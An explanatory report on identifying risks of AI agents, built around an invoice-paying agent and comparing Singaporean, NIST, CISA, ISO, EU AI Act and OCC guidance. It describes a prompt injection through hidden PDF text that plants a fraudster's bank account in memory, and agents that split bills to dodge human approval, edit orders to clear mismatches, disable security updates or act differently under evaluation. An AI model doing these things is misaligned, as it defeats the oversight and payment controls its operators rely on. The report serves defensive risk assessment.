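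New case studies show how companies have applied the advice. Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, built an agent to handle its own IT requests. Beforehand, the company scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

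The case study reports how much Dayos saved in licence fees but not how often the agent made mistakes. Even so, scoring types of action separately is a good idea. The invoice agent treats all payments under $5,000 alike, yet the first payment to a bank account is much riskier than the twentieth.

Another case study concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that came with few security controls. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw unmodified for financial transactions. It also prefers that the system enforce approval rules, because an agent may forget rules in its prompt or an attacker may bypass them. Similarly, hidden text in a PDF could override the invoice agent's $5,000 limit if the limit is only in the agent's instructions, but not if the payment system enforces it.

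### Tracing untrusted data

Assessing an agent's capabilities one at a time does not show how an attacker could move from one to another. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore addresses this in an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems. The addendum advises system owners to identify risks from an agent's capabilities, for example by mapping its workflows to find points an attacker could exploit. IMDA recommends the addendum for guidance on threat modelling and on taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system.

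Taint tracing comes from software security. An engineer draws the workflow and marks as tainted every input that an outsider could control. Anything that depends on a tainted input is also tainted until a check makes it safe. The engineer then marks the sensitive actions, such as sending money or deleting a file, and looks for tainted data that can reach them without an adequate check.

A single tainted document can affect everything an agent does next, including which tool it chooses, whereas a false name typed into a conventional program's form usually stays in the name field. GovTech Singapore's *What is a Baseline?* warns that in a linear system, tainted inputs spread from one agent to the next. A central orchestrator can confine a failure to one agent, but a problem in the orchestrator may affect all the others.

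MAESTRO lacks a technique for finding threats that cross layers, and taint tracing provides one. Khoo and colleagues complain that threat modelling is complex, and they say the same of a taint-tracing approach from the chipmaker Nvidia. An engineer could probably map one agent with a handful of tools in an afternoon, but a company with dozens of changing agents would struggle to keep its maps up to date. The company could use capabilities to choose which agents to trace, selecting only those that both read material from outsiders and can take a sensitive action.

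### What capabilities add, and what they miss

A trait profile might not distinguish the invoice agent from the agent that books meeting rooms, but capabilities do, because only the invoice agent can make business transactions. However, GovTech's definition of a business transaction includes reservations as well as payments, so an agent that books restaurant tables would get the same entries as the invoice agent. The team would have to rely on the impact ratings to tell them apart.

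An agent's capabilities are a much weaker guide to risks that depend on who is affected. The small supplier is at risk because it has no website. If it built one, the risk would disappear without any change in the agent's capabilities. GovTech's hazards include biased decisions, but none of the 46 risks in the register concerns an agent that treats some people or companies unfairly when it acts.

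Financial loss is also missing from the nine hazards, which is strange for a framework that covers business transactions. The register's entry on unauthorised transactions covers payments outside the agent's limits, but the second payment in the double payment case is under $5,000 and breaks no rule. A team could describe the case as a failure of the agent's capability to make transactions, but none of the nine hazards obviously fits. Khoo and colleagues intend the categories as a heuristic, so the team should add one for financial loss. Under IMDA's framework, the double payment is an erroneous action.

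The word "autonomously" creates another gap. The invoice agent cannot pay a $9,000 bill by itself, so a team could leave large payments out of its assessment. But if the employee who approves those payments always accepts the agent's recommendation, the approval provides very little protection.

### The invoice agent's capabilities

The engineer compares the invoice agent with GovTech's 13 capabilities and finds that it has eight.

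| Capability | What the agent can do | One risk this brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Business transactions | Pay invoices under $5,000 | It splits a larger bill to avoid approval |
| Managing files and data | Read invoices, and read or change orders | It follows instructions hidden in a PDF |
| Internet search | Look up suppliers through the second agent | It relies on a false or outdated page |
| Delegation | Tell the second agent what to look up | It gives the second agent a task it cannot do properly |
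| Planning | Decide how to resolve a mismatch | It edits the order so that the invoice matches |
| Choosing tools | Decide which system to use next | It makes a payment when it should have asked an employee |
| Natural language | Write recommendations for employees | It invents a reason to approve an invoice |
| Other programmatic interfaces | Send requests to the payment system | It misreads a field and pays in the wrong currency |

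She should also check whether the agent's login lets it send email as well as read it. If it does, the agent has a ninth capability, official communication, and might promise a supplier a payment date that the company cannot meet.

The eight capabilities bring in 20 risks from the register, and components and design add 18. The engineer therefore has to rate 38 of the 46 risks, only eight fewer than the full list. The capabilities help her more in dividing the work, because she can give the clerk the entries on transactions and keep the ones on interfaces. The register also suggests a useful control for transactions, in which the agent only proposes payments and a separate program carries them out. That program could cap the daily total as well as enforce the $5,000 limit.

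### One invoice through the workflow

To trace an untrusted input, the engineer imagines a fraudster sending an invoice in a regular supplier's name. The PDF contains a hidden instruction for the agent to save a new bank account for that supplier.

1. The email arrives in the mailbox. Anyone can write to this address, so she marks the message and its attachment as tainted.
2. The PDF software extracts all the text, including the hidden part, and checks none of it.
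3. The model reads the text together with its own instructions. From this point on, anything the agent does could be tainted.
4. The agent saves the new account number to its memory, where no check takes place. The memory is now tainted too.
5. The agent compares the invoice with the order database, finds no matching order and refuses to pay.
6. A week later the real supplier sends a real invoice. It matches an order, so the agent takes the account number from its memory and pays the fraudster.

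At step 5, the company's check appears to have worked. The payment at step 6 comes from a genuine invoice, so an investigator who looked only at that invoice would find nothing wrong. The trace leads back to step 4, where the phone call to the supplier should happen.

Because the agent can edit orders, hidden text could also get it to change an order to match a false invoice. The comparison at step 5 would then be between two sets of figures that both came from the fraudster.

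The engineer cannot keep all tainted data away from the payment system, because the agent's job is to make payments based on outsiders' documents. So she goes through the invoice field by field and asks how each one is checked. The amount is checked against the order database, and the account number could be checked with a phone call. Nothing checks the invoice number, so her search for fraud also leads her to the double payment.

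## Guidance from national cybersecurity agencies

Taint tracing requires an engineer who can draw an agent's workflow. In 2026, government security specialists outside Singapore produced two documents that a team can use earlier, when it is still working out what to look for: a joint guide to adopting agents and NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

### Who wrote the joint guidance, and for whom

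The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Its co-authors are the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

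The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and industry. They mark each group of recommendations as most relevant to developers, vendors, or operators of agents. A company that buys an agent to process invoices is an operator, but it can use the advice for developers to decide what to ask the vendor.

The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity work, because AI agents run on ordinary software and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. A company following this advice would add the invoice agent's risks to the list it already keeps for those systems.

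### The five categories

**Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In one example, an attacker uses a minor tool to gain a procurement agent's broad permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with less authority uses to do what they could not do themselves. They also mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

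**Design and configuration risks** come from insecure choices in setting up a system. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent relies on permissions it obtained at start-up instead of checking each request, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

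**Behaviour risks** cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. In one example, an agent that installs software patches can write to most of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. This example is odd because the agent does what the insider asks, and narrower permissions would have stopped it. A clearer example in the same category is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a team could test for a risk and still miss it.

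Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the example, much of the damage begins before any attacker is involved. A small flaw causes planning, retrieval and execution agents to keep passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources, and some agents produce false outputs that others accept. One agent then selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. False information spreads, and sensitive data are exposed.

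**Accountability risks** arise when nobody can establish why an agent acted as it did. The agencies give the example of several agents that together approve a payment or update a record incorrectly. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so the organisation cannot identify the cause, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules. The agencies also include hallucination here, although a team might look for it under behaviour.

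The categories overlap because they describe different stages of a failure. Excessive privileges are a risk source, deleting the logs is an event, and an untraceable error is a problem the organisation discovers afterwards. A team would do better to use the five categories as prompts for identifying risks than to argue about where each risk belongs.

### Where the search procedure comes from

The agencies advise operators to identify risks through threat modelling with up-to-date taxonomies, such as those from OWASP and MITRE, but give no step-by-step procedure. They caution that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. OWASP's Top 10 for agents, which they include as further reading, should help cover those attacks.

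They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is mostly risk analysis, but a team that goes through the actions one by one may also notice new risks.

The most promising technique is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also has a version for security. The agencies recommend it to security practitioners and researchers for risks that emerge from interactions between components.

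An analyst using STPA first defines the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, the analyst then considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- the action does not happen when it should;
- it happens when it should not;
- it happens too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

For the invoice agent, one control action is "pay this invoice". If the payment does not happen when it should, a supplier goes unpaid, and the analyst has to ask why. One possible reason is that the supplier has no website for the second agent to find. If the payment happens when it should not, the invoice may be forged or already paid. The engineer who used MAESTRO and the OWASP Top 10 missed the double payment, but it comes up in this analysis without anyone having to imagine an attacker. The fourth question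 hardly applies because a payment is instantaneous.

STPA takes time and some training, and the agencies provide only links to outside material on it. A company that reads the guidance just for its five categories will probably overlook STPA.

### Start with low-risk tasks

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value. An organisation that goes ahead should deploy the agent in phases, giving it more access and autonomy only as evaluations justify it, and taking them away after failures. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

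The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is sensible, but the agencies do not define "low-risk", so a company has to identify at least the main risks of a task before it can tell whether the advice permits an agent. The guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring approval from both a person and several agents. These controls seem inconsistent with the advice to avoid such tasks, though the agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

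The invoice agent would be a poor first project by this standard. It sends money and sees bank details, and payment approvals appear in two of the agencies' five scenarios. The company could begin with an agent that only compares invoices with orders and reports discrepancies. If that goes well, the agent could prepare payments for an employee to send. As a final step, it could pay small invoices without approval, perhaps only to accounts the company has paid before.

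### NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks

NIST published the initial public draft of Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft gives people who design, deploy or govern AI systems a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations. It continues an earlier NIST series and sorts attacks by type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

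The previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dimensions and shows how they work. The table applies four of them to the hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF.

| Dimension | Main options in the 2025 edition | The hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment, because the agent is already in use |
| Goal | Disrupting availability, violating integrity or compromising privacy; for generative AI, also getting around restrictions on misuse | Violating integrity, because the payment goes to the wrong account |
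| Capabilities | Examples include control of training data, the model or its source code, and the ability to send queries | The attacker can send a document that the agent will read |
| Knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box), or little or none (black-box) | Little, because the attacker may only guess that an AI system reads the invoices |

Changing one answer at a time can reveal further risks. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions arrive through outside material, under availability and privacy as well as integrity. An engineer who had thought only about stolen payments might also consider a PDF that makes the agent reveal another supplier's bank details or stop processing invoices.

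How the company should test its defences depends on what the attacker knows. A former employee who knows which filter the company uses can design a document to get past it, so a filter that stops every document in a simple test may still offer little protection. The 2025 edition counts these "adaptive" attacks, which take the defences into account, as white-box attacks. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), responses to NIST's request for information on agents cited adaptive attacks that bypassed defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking more than 90% of the time.

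The 2025 edition also introduced an index with an identifier for each type of attack. Vassilev said in a presentation that the index allows precise references to attacks and mitigations, and could help companies build products that check compliance. For example, a buyer could ask a vendor for test results on NISTAML.015, the identifier for indirect prompt injection, without first agreeing on what the term covers.

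The 2026 draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them, which NIST intends for navigation and detailed referencing. This is a considerable change from the 2025 edition, whose section on agent security took up less than a page, although that edition covered some of the relevant attacks under other headings. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) credits it with covering poisoned knowledge bases, and prompt injection through shared conversation histories and stored memory. The index should help teams that do not know the vocabulary of machine learning security find the attacks relevant to their agents.

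### Failures with and without an attacker

The joint guidance covers agents that game their goals, misread vague instructions, hallucinate or make errors nobody can trace, all of which can happen without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy without an attacker. NIST deals with some of these failures elsewhere, for instance in the practices for control incidents it published with two other agencies in October 2026.

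The narrower scope makes the taxonomy more precise. An engineer can systematically vary an attacker's goal, means and knowledge, whereas a misunderstanding between an agent and its owner has no goal to classify. The joint guidance can include such failures because its categories are looser, but the team must do more work to turn a category into a specific risk.

The taxonomy also leaves out some risks that involve an attacker. The 2025 edition covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves more traditional attacks on computer systems to other taxonomies. For example, a dishonest supplier who splits a large bill exploits the company's approval rule, and the same trick would work on a conventional program. The company would need ordinary fraud checks to find the split bill.

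### The invoice agent in the five categories

The engineer applies the joint guidance by sorting the risks she already knows into its categories and looking for new risks. Suppose she also learns that the $5,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and that the PDF software runs under the agent's service account.

| Category | Risks of the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Privilege | Anyone who hijacks the agent can change orders as well as send payments |
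| Design and configuration | An attacker who compromises the PDF software gains access to the payment system; a hidden instruction can override the $5,000 limit |
| Behaviour | The agent edits an order to clear a mismatch, or splits a $9,000 bill to avoid the approval queue |
| Structural | False bank details pass from a web page through the second agent into memory |
| Accountability | The logs show that the service account made a payment, but not which email led to it |

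The entry on the PDF software is new, because she had not previously considered what its permissions would let an attacker do.

The hidden instruction to save a false bank account fits several categories. The agent following it is a behaviour risk, its path into the agent's memory is a structural risk, and the lack of a record linking the later payment to the original email is an accountability risk. If the instruction also tells the agent to change an order, excessive privileges add a privilege risk and increase the harm. She should enter the risk once and note all four categories, because each suggests a different control, such as filtering incoming documents or removing the agent's permission to edit orders.

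The double payment doesn't clearly fit any of the agencies' risk categories. It could fall under design and configuration, though the agencies' examples there all concern access and the cause here is a missing payment record. It also isn't a hallucination, because the agent correctly reports that the invoice matches an order.

The case of the small supplier with no website fits the agencies' guidance no better. The agencies mention bias as something to monitor, but they describe the consequences of agents mainly as security incidents, privacy breaches, disruption and lost productivity for the organisation that uses them. A late payment to a supplier could therefore easily go unrecorded.

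Finally, the employee who approves large invoices may stop reading them. The agencies rely heavily on human approval as a control, but none of their five categories covers a person who approves without reading.

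## The ISO standards and the EU AI Act

The cybersecurity agencies' joint guidance is voluntary, and no outsider checks the risks that companies list when they follow it. The ISO standards and the EU AI Act make outside checks possible. An auditor can certify that a company's management of AI meets one of the standards, and from December 2027 the Act will require providers of certain AI systems to identify the risks those systems pose.

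### How ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000

ISO 31000 sets out a process for managing any kind of risk and contains nothing specific to AI. The AI version is *Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC, 2023), better known as ISO/IEC 23894. According to the OECD, it follows the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds material specific to AI.

The steps from risk identification to treatment stay in the same order. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, an organisation first defines the scope, context and risk criteria, and consults, monitors and keeps records throughout. Setting the criteria early makes it harder for a manager to see how large a loss would be and then decide that it is acceptable.

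The organisation identifies risks by listing its assets and their value, the risk sources, the events that could occur, the existing controls and the consequences. For the invoice agent, the obvious assets are the company's money and its suppliers' bank details, but the order database is also an asset. If the agent edits a price in an order to make an invoice match, purchasing staff may later rely on the altered price when negotiating with the supplier. The engineer had seen that the edited order could lead to a wrong payment, but had not considered the later effects of a false record.

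The organisation lists existing controls separately, so a risk stays on the list even after a control makes it unlikely, whereas it can drop off under GovTech's method.

The standard's annexes list common objectives for AI, such as fairness and security, and common risk sources, such as the level of automation. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* presents these as the two things to examine when identifying risks. Objectives matter because ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on them. A company that aims only to cut accounting costs may never record the delays of the small supplier with no website. If it also aims to treat suppliers fairly, the delays are plainly a risk.

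### What an auditor can check

Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, which offers guidance, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. Dhiman explains that accredited bodies certify organisations that meet the standard, typically for three years with an annual surveillance audit.

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set risk criteria and use an assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. The organisation assesses the likelihood of each risk and the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and documents how it did so. It then compares its controls with the 38 in Annex A and justifies omitting any of them. If a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, the organisation also carries out an impact assessment,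 which ISO/IEC 42005 describes in more detail.

An auditor of the company with the invoice agent could therefore ask who rated the risk of double payment, on what scale, and whether anyone reviewed the rating after the agent gained a new tool. Such questions put some pressure on teams to explain why their lists differ, which NIST's Map function does not. But a company can follow a consistent process and still overlook the same risk every year. If nobody there has heard of prompt injection, the documents may be in perfect order without mentioning it. An auditor who knows about agents might notice, but certifying the company's management system does not establish that the agent is safe.

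Koch (2026) makes a related criticism in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, arguing that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls on its actions. He describes the ISO and NIST documents as technology-agnostic by design. Koch relies on public descriptions of the ISO standards rather than a reading of every clause, but his argument follows from the purpose of a management standard.

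Koch's example is a procurement agent similar to the invoice agent. A company can turn "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" into a software check that runs before each order, but it can't do this for "supplier ranking should remain fair", because someone has to judge what is fair in each case. Koch assigns that requirement to the ranking's design, periodic audits and human review. The small supplier's delays would need similar treatment, because no simple rule can determine when a missing website is suspicious.

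### The Act sorts systems before anyone assesses them

Under the ISO standards, each organisation decides which of its systems are risky. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, specifies much of this in advance. It prohibits some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and requires transparency for some others. It places no specific obligations on most AI systems.

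A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and access to self-employment;
- essential private and public services;
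- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Only particular uses within these areas count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

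A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify. Human approval does not by itself remove a system from the category, because the Commission considers oversight a requirement for high-risk systems.

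The draft guidelines also prevent companies from claiming the exemption by dividing a task among several systems, an approach that would suit agents particularly well. Suppose a company uses three agents for recruitment, one to extract qualifications from applications, one to score the applicants and one to write to the best ones. The extraction agent might look like a narrow procedural tool. Under the draft guidelines, however, the three count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an applicant, and none of them qualifies for the exemption.

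### Identifying risks under Article 9

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate risks that appear in data collected after release, and adopt measures against the risks it has found.

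The text mentions only intended use in the step on identifying risks, and adds misuse in the next step, on estimating them. But a provider has to identify a risk from misuse before estimating it. One foreseeable misuse of the recruitment agents is using their scores to choose which existing employees to dismiss. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* reproduces a definition of foreseeable misuse that also includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. For instance, an applicant's own AI might write an application that manipulates the scoring agent.

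The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered all foreseeable risks, but the final law covers only those a provider could reasonably foresee, a less demanding but also less precise standard. Published threat lists probably increase the number of risks that meet it over time. For example, a provider whose agent reads outside documents can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable now that OWASP, NIST and six cybersecurity agencies have all described it.

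Article 9 is not yet binding because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. The dates below come from *Article 113* of the amended Act and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
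| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025, with some additions from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the official European standards that give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first of these standards came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, while the rest are still in development. Following ISO/IEC 23894 may help a provider prepare for Article 9, but it does not yet give the provider a presumption of compliance.

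### How model developers identify systemic risks

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the invoice agent. Developers of the most advanced models must assess "systemic" risks, which arise from the models' most powerful capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. To show that they comply, developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter sets out how to identify these risks.

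The developer first compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers incidents, near misses and information about similar models. It then examines where each risk could come from and what it would be like, for example whether it could spread faster than anyone could respond or would be hard to reverse, and decides which risks are systemic. Whatever the result, the developer must include four risks:

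- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers.

For every systemic risk, the developer also writes scenarios of how it might occur. These give the developer a sequence of events to test, rather than only a heading such as "loss of control".

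The Code is especially useful for agents because it distinguishes a model's capabilities, propensities, and affordances as sources of risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as plan over a long period or use tools. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as hallucinate or collude with other AI systems. Affordances are conditions around the model that allow or limit what it does, such as its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. Samwald and colleagues give open-ended lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other risk sources.

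Suppose the invoice agent splits a $9,000 bill into two payments of $4,500. To do this, it needs the capability to work out that two smaller payments would avoid the approval queue, a propensity to get around the rule instead of waiting, and an affordance, which here is access to the payment system. GovTech's definition of a capability combines what the agent can do with what its permissions allow. The Code separates the two and adds propensity, which is what the model tends to do. The distinction matters when the supplier updates the model, because the agent's propensity to split payments could change while its tools and permissions stay the same.

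A developer can't measure an affordance by testing a model alone in a laboratory. The Code therefore requires evaluations that match the model's expected use, including the tools it is likely to have. The chapter applies to models, not whole AI systems, but developers still have to consider the software that others will build a model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

The invoice agent's ordinary failures are far too small to count as systemic risks. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs explain that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations. They warned that the Act's threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The company running the invoice agent has no duties under the Code, but its engineer could still use the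 three kinds of risk source. She knows the agent's affordances better than the model's developer does, though the developer should know more about its propensities.

### Can an intended purpose describe an agent?

The purpose of an agent that matches invoices can be stated in one sentence, but the purpose of a general office assistant can't. The assistant might sort the post one day and rank job applicants the next because a manager asks, which is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act.

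Osmond and Jego think the Act's foundational flaw is its reliance on a static intended purpose. They argue that a developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps because the agent works out its own route to a goal, and that the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" fails for the same reason. They also think the Act's division between providers and deployers breaks down. A company that takes an openly available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database has changed what the system can do, although someone else built the model. Dhiman reports a broader complaint among legal scholars that a system's class depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list rather than on how likely and severe the harm would be in context.

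Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for many purposes and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. For example, a provider whose advertising shows an AI assistant ranking job applicants can't avoid this by excluding recruitment only in its terms of service. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment and a customer changes the assistant's purpose to include it, the customer can take on the provider's obligations.

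In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission also maintains that the Act needs no separate category for agents because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient, though it calls its thinking preliminary. Bertuzzi's (2026) *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* reported similar remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and noted that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

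The argument about unforeseeable steps seems weaker than Osmond and Jego suggest. A provider can foresee that an agent with access to a payment system might pay the wrong account, even if it can't predict the agent's exact sequence of tool calls. Elsewhere in the article, they criticise the UK's data protection regulator for worrying that an agent's purposes might be too wide, and reply that the agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. If that is right, a provider can foresee many of the possible harms by examining those tools.

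The argument about roles is stronger. The draft guidelines state when a customer becomes responsible, but a company that connects one more database to its assistant may not know whether it has become responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this question.

Neither side has a good answer for an agent that moves into a high-risk use without anyone intending it. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to reduce losses from unreliable suppliers, and the agent begins to rate the personal finances of self-employed people before it pays deposits. A classification made before deployment would probably miss this use, because the provider never advertised it and the customer never asked for it. Someone would have to notice the change while the agent was running.

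The Commission's approach could also classify a general assistant as high-risk even though nearly all its customers use it to sort mail. Its provider would then have to meet the full requirements or write a much narrower description. Classifying agents by what they can do would avoid the dependence on marketing materials, but it would make even more assistants high-risk. The draft's approach seems workable for products with a clear market and weakest for agents whose instructions change often.

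The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Classifying the invoice agent

If the company operates in the EU and built the invoice agent for its own use, with a language model from an outside supplier, it would be both provider and deployer of the agent. The agent is an AI system under the Act, because it infers from documents what to pay and its decisions affect the world. It performs no prohibited practice and is not part of a regulated product.

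That leaves Annex III, which does not list paying suppliers' bills, so the agent is not high-risk and the company does not need any of the exemptions. Neither the approval step for large invoices nor the amount of money at stake changes this result.

Two changes could alter the classification. Annex III includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, and the draft guidelines generally count sole traders as natural persons. An agent that assessed a self-employed supplier's personal finances could therefore be high-risk, but one that used only business data would not be. The employment category could apply if the company had the agent decide which freelancers get more work.

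If the agent writes to suppliers, the transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 may require the company to tell them they are dealing with AI. The Act does not require the company to identify the agent's risks, although data protection law still applies to suppliers' personal details. Even if the agent were high-risk, the assessment required by Article 9 would cover only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would not cover a double payment, which harms only the company's finances.

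### The invoice agent's ISO risk register

An ISO risk register can record both financial losses and harm to suppliers. The engineer and the accounts clerk fill one in using the five things an organisation identifies under ISO/IEC 23894, with the amounts from their earlier estimates.

| Asset | Risk source | Event | Existing control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's money | The order database does not record payments | A supplier sends a reminder and the agent pays twice | Matching invoices to orders, which does not detect the repeat | About $1,200 a month that suppliers do not return |
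| Suppliers' bank details | The model cannot reliably separate instructions from information | Hidden text in a PDF saves a false account to memory | None | Perhaps $40,000 before the supplier complains |
| Accurate order records | The service account can edit orders | The agent changes a price to clear a mismatch | None | An overpayment, and a false price in later negotiations |
| Fair treatment of suppliers | The agent treats a missing website as suspicious | It repeatedly holds up a genuine invoice | None | A small business runs short of cash |
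| Sound approval of large payments | Employees trust the agent's recommendations | An employee approves a false invoice without reading it | The approval step itself | A loss of more than $5,000 |

The column for existing controls is the most informative. In the first row, a control exists but checks for the wrong thing, which a team that only ticked "invoice matching in place" would have missed. In the last row, the control is itself what fails, so the company cannot count it as protection without examining how people carry it out.

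To satisfy an auditor, the company also needs to record how it rated each risk, who is responsible for it and what they decided to do. The loss from double payments is below the manager's tolerance, so he may accept it if he signs the decision.

The row on bank details is the least satisfactory because it records a single event instead of the whole route that the engineer traced. She should attach her trace to the row, since the row alone doesn't show where a check would stop the fraud.

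## Sorting agents into tiers by consequence

The EU AI Act classifies systems by purpose, so an agent that pays suppliers stays off its high-risk list whether it can spend $5,000 or $5 million. Bank supervisors care more about the amount. Under their approach, each AI system gets a risk tier based on how much harm it could do, and the tier determines how much scrutiny and control the system receives.

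### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026 it published *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* for the examiners who inspect those banks. "Super Intelligence" is the federal term for AI, and the framework covers everyday uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

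The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably study it anyway to learn what their examiners may raise. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

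The OCC's framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
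| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and answers for it | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers from them | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

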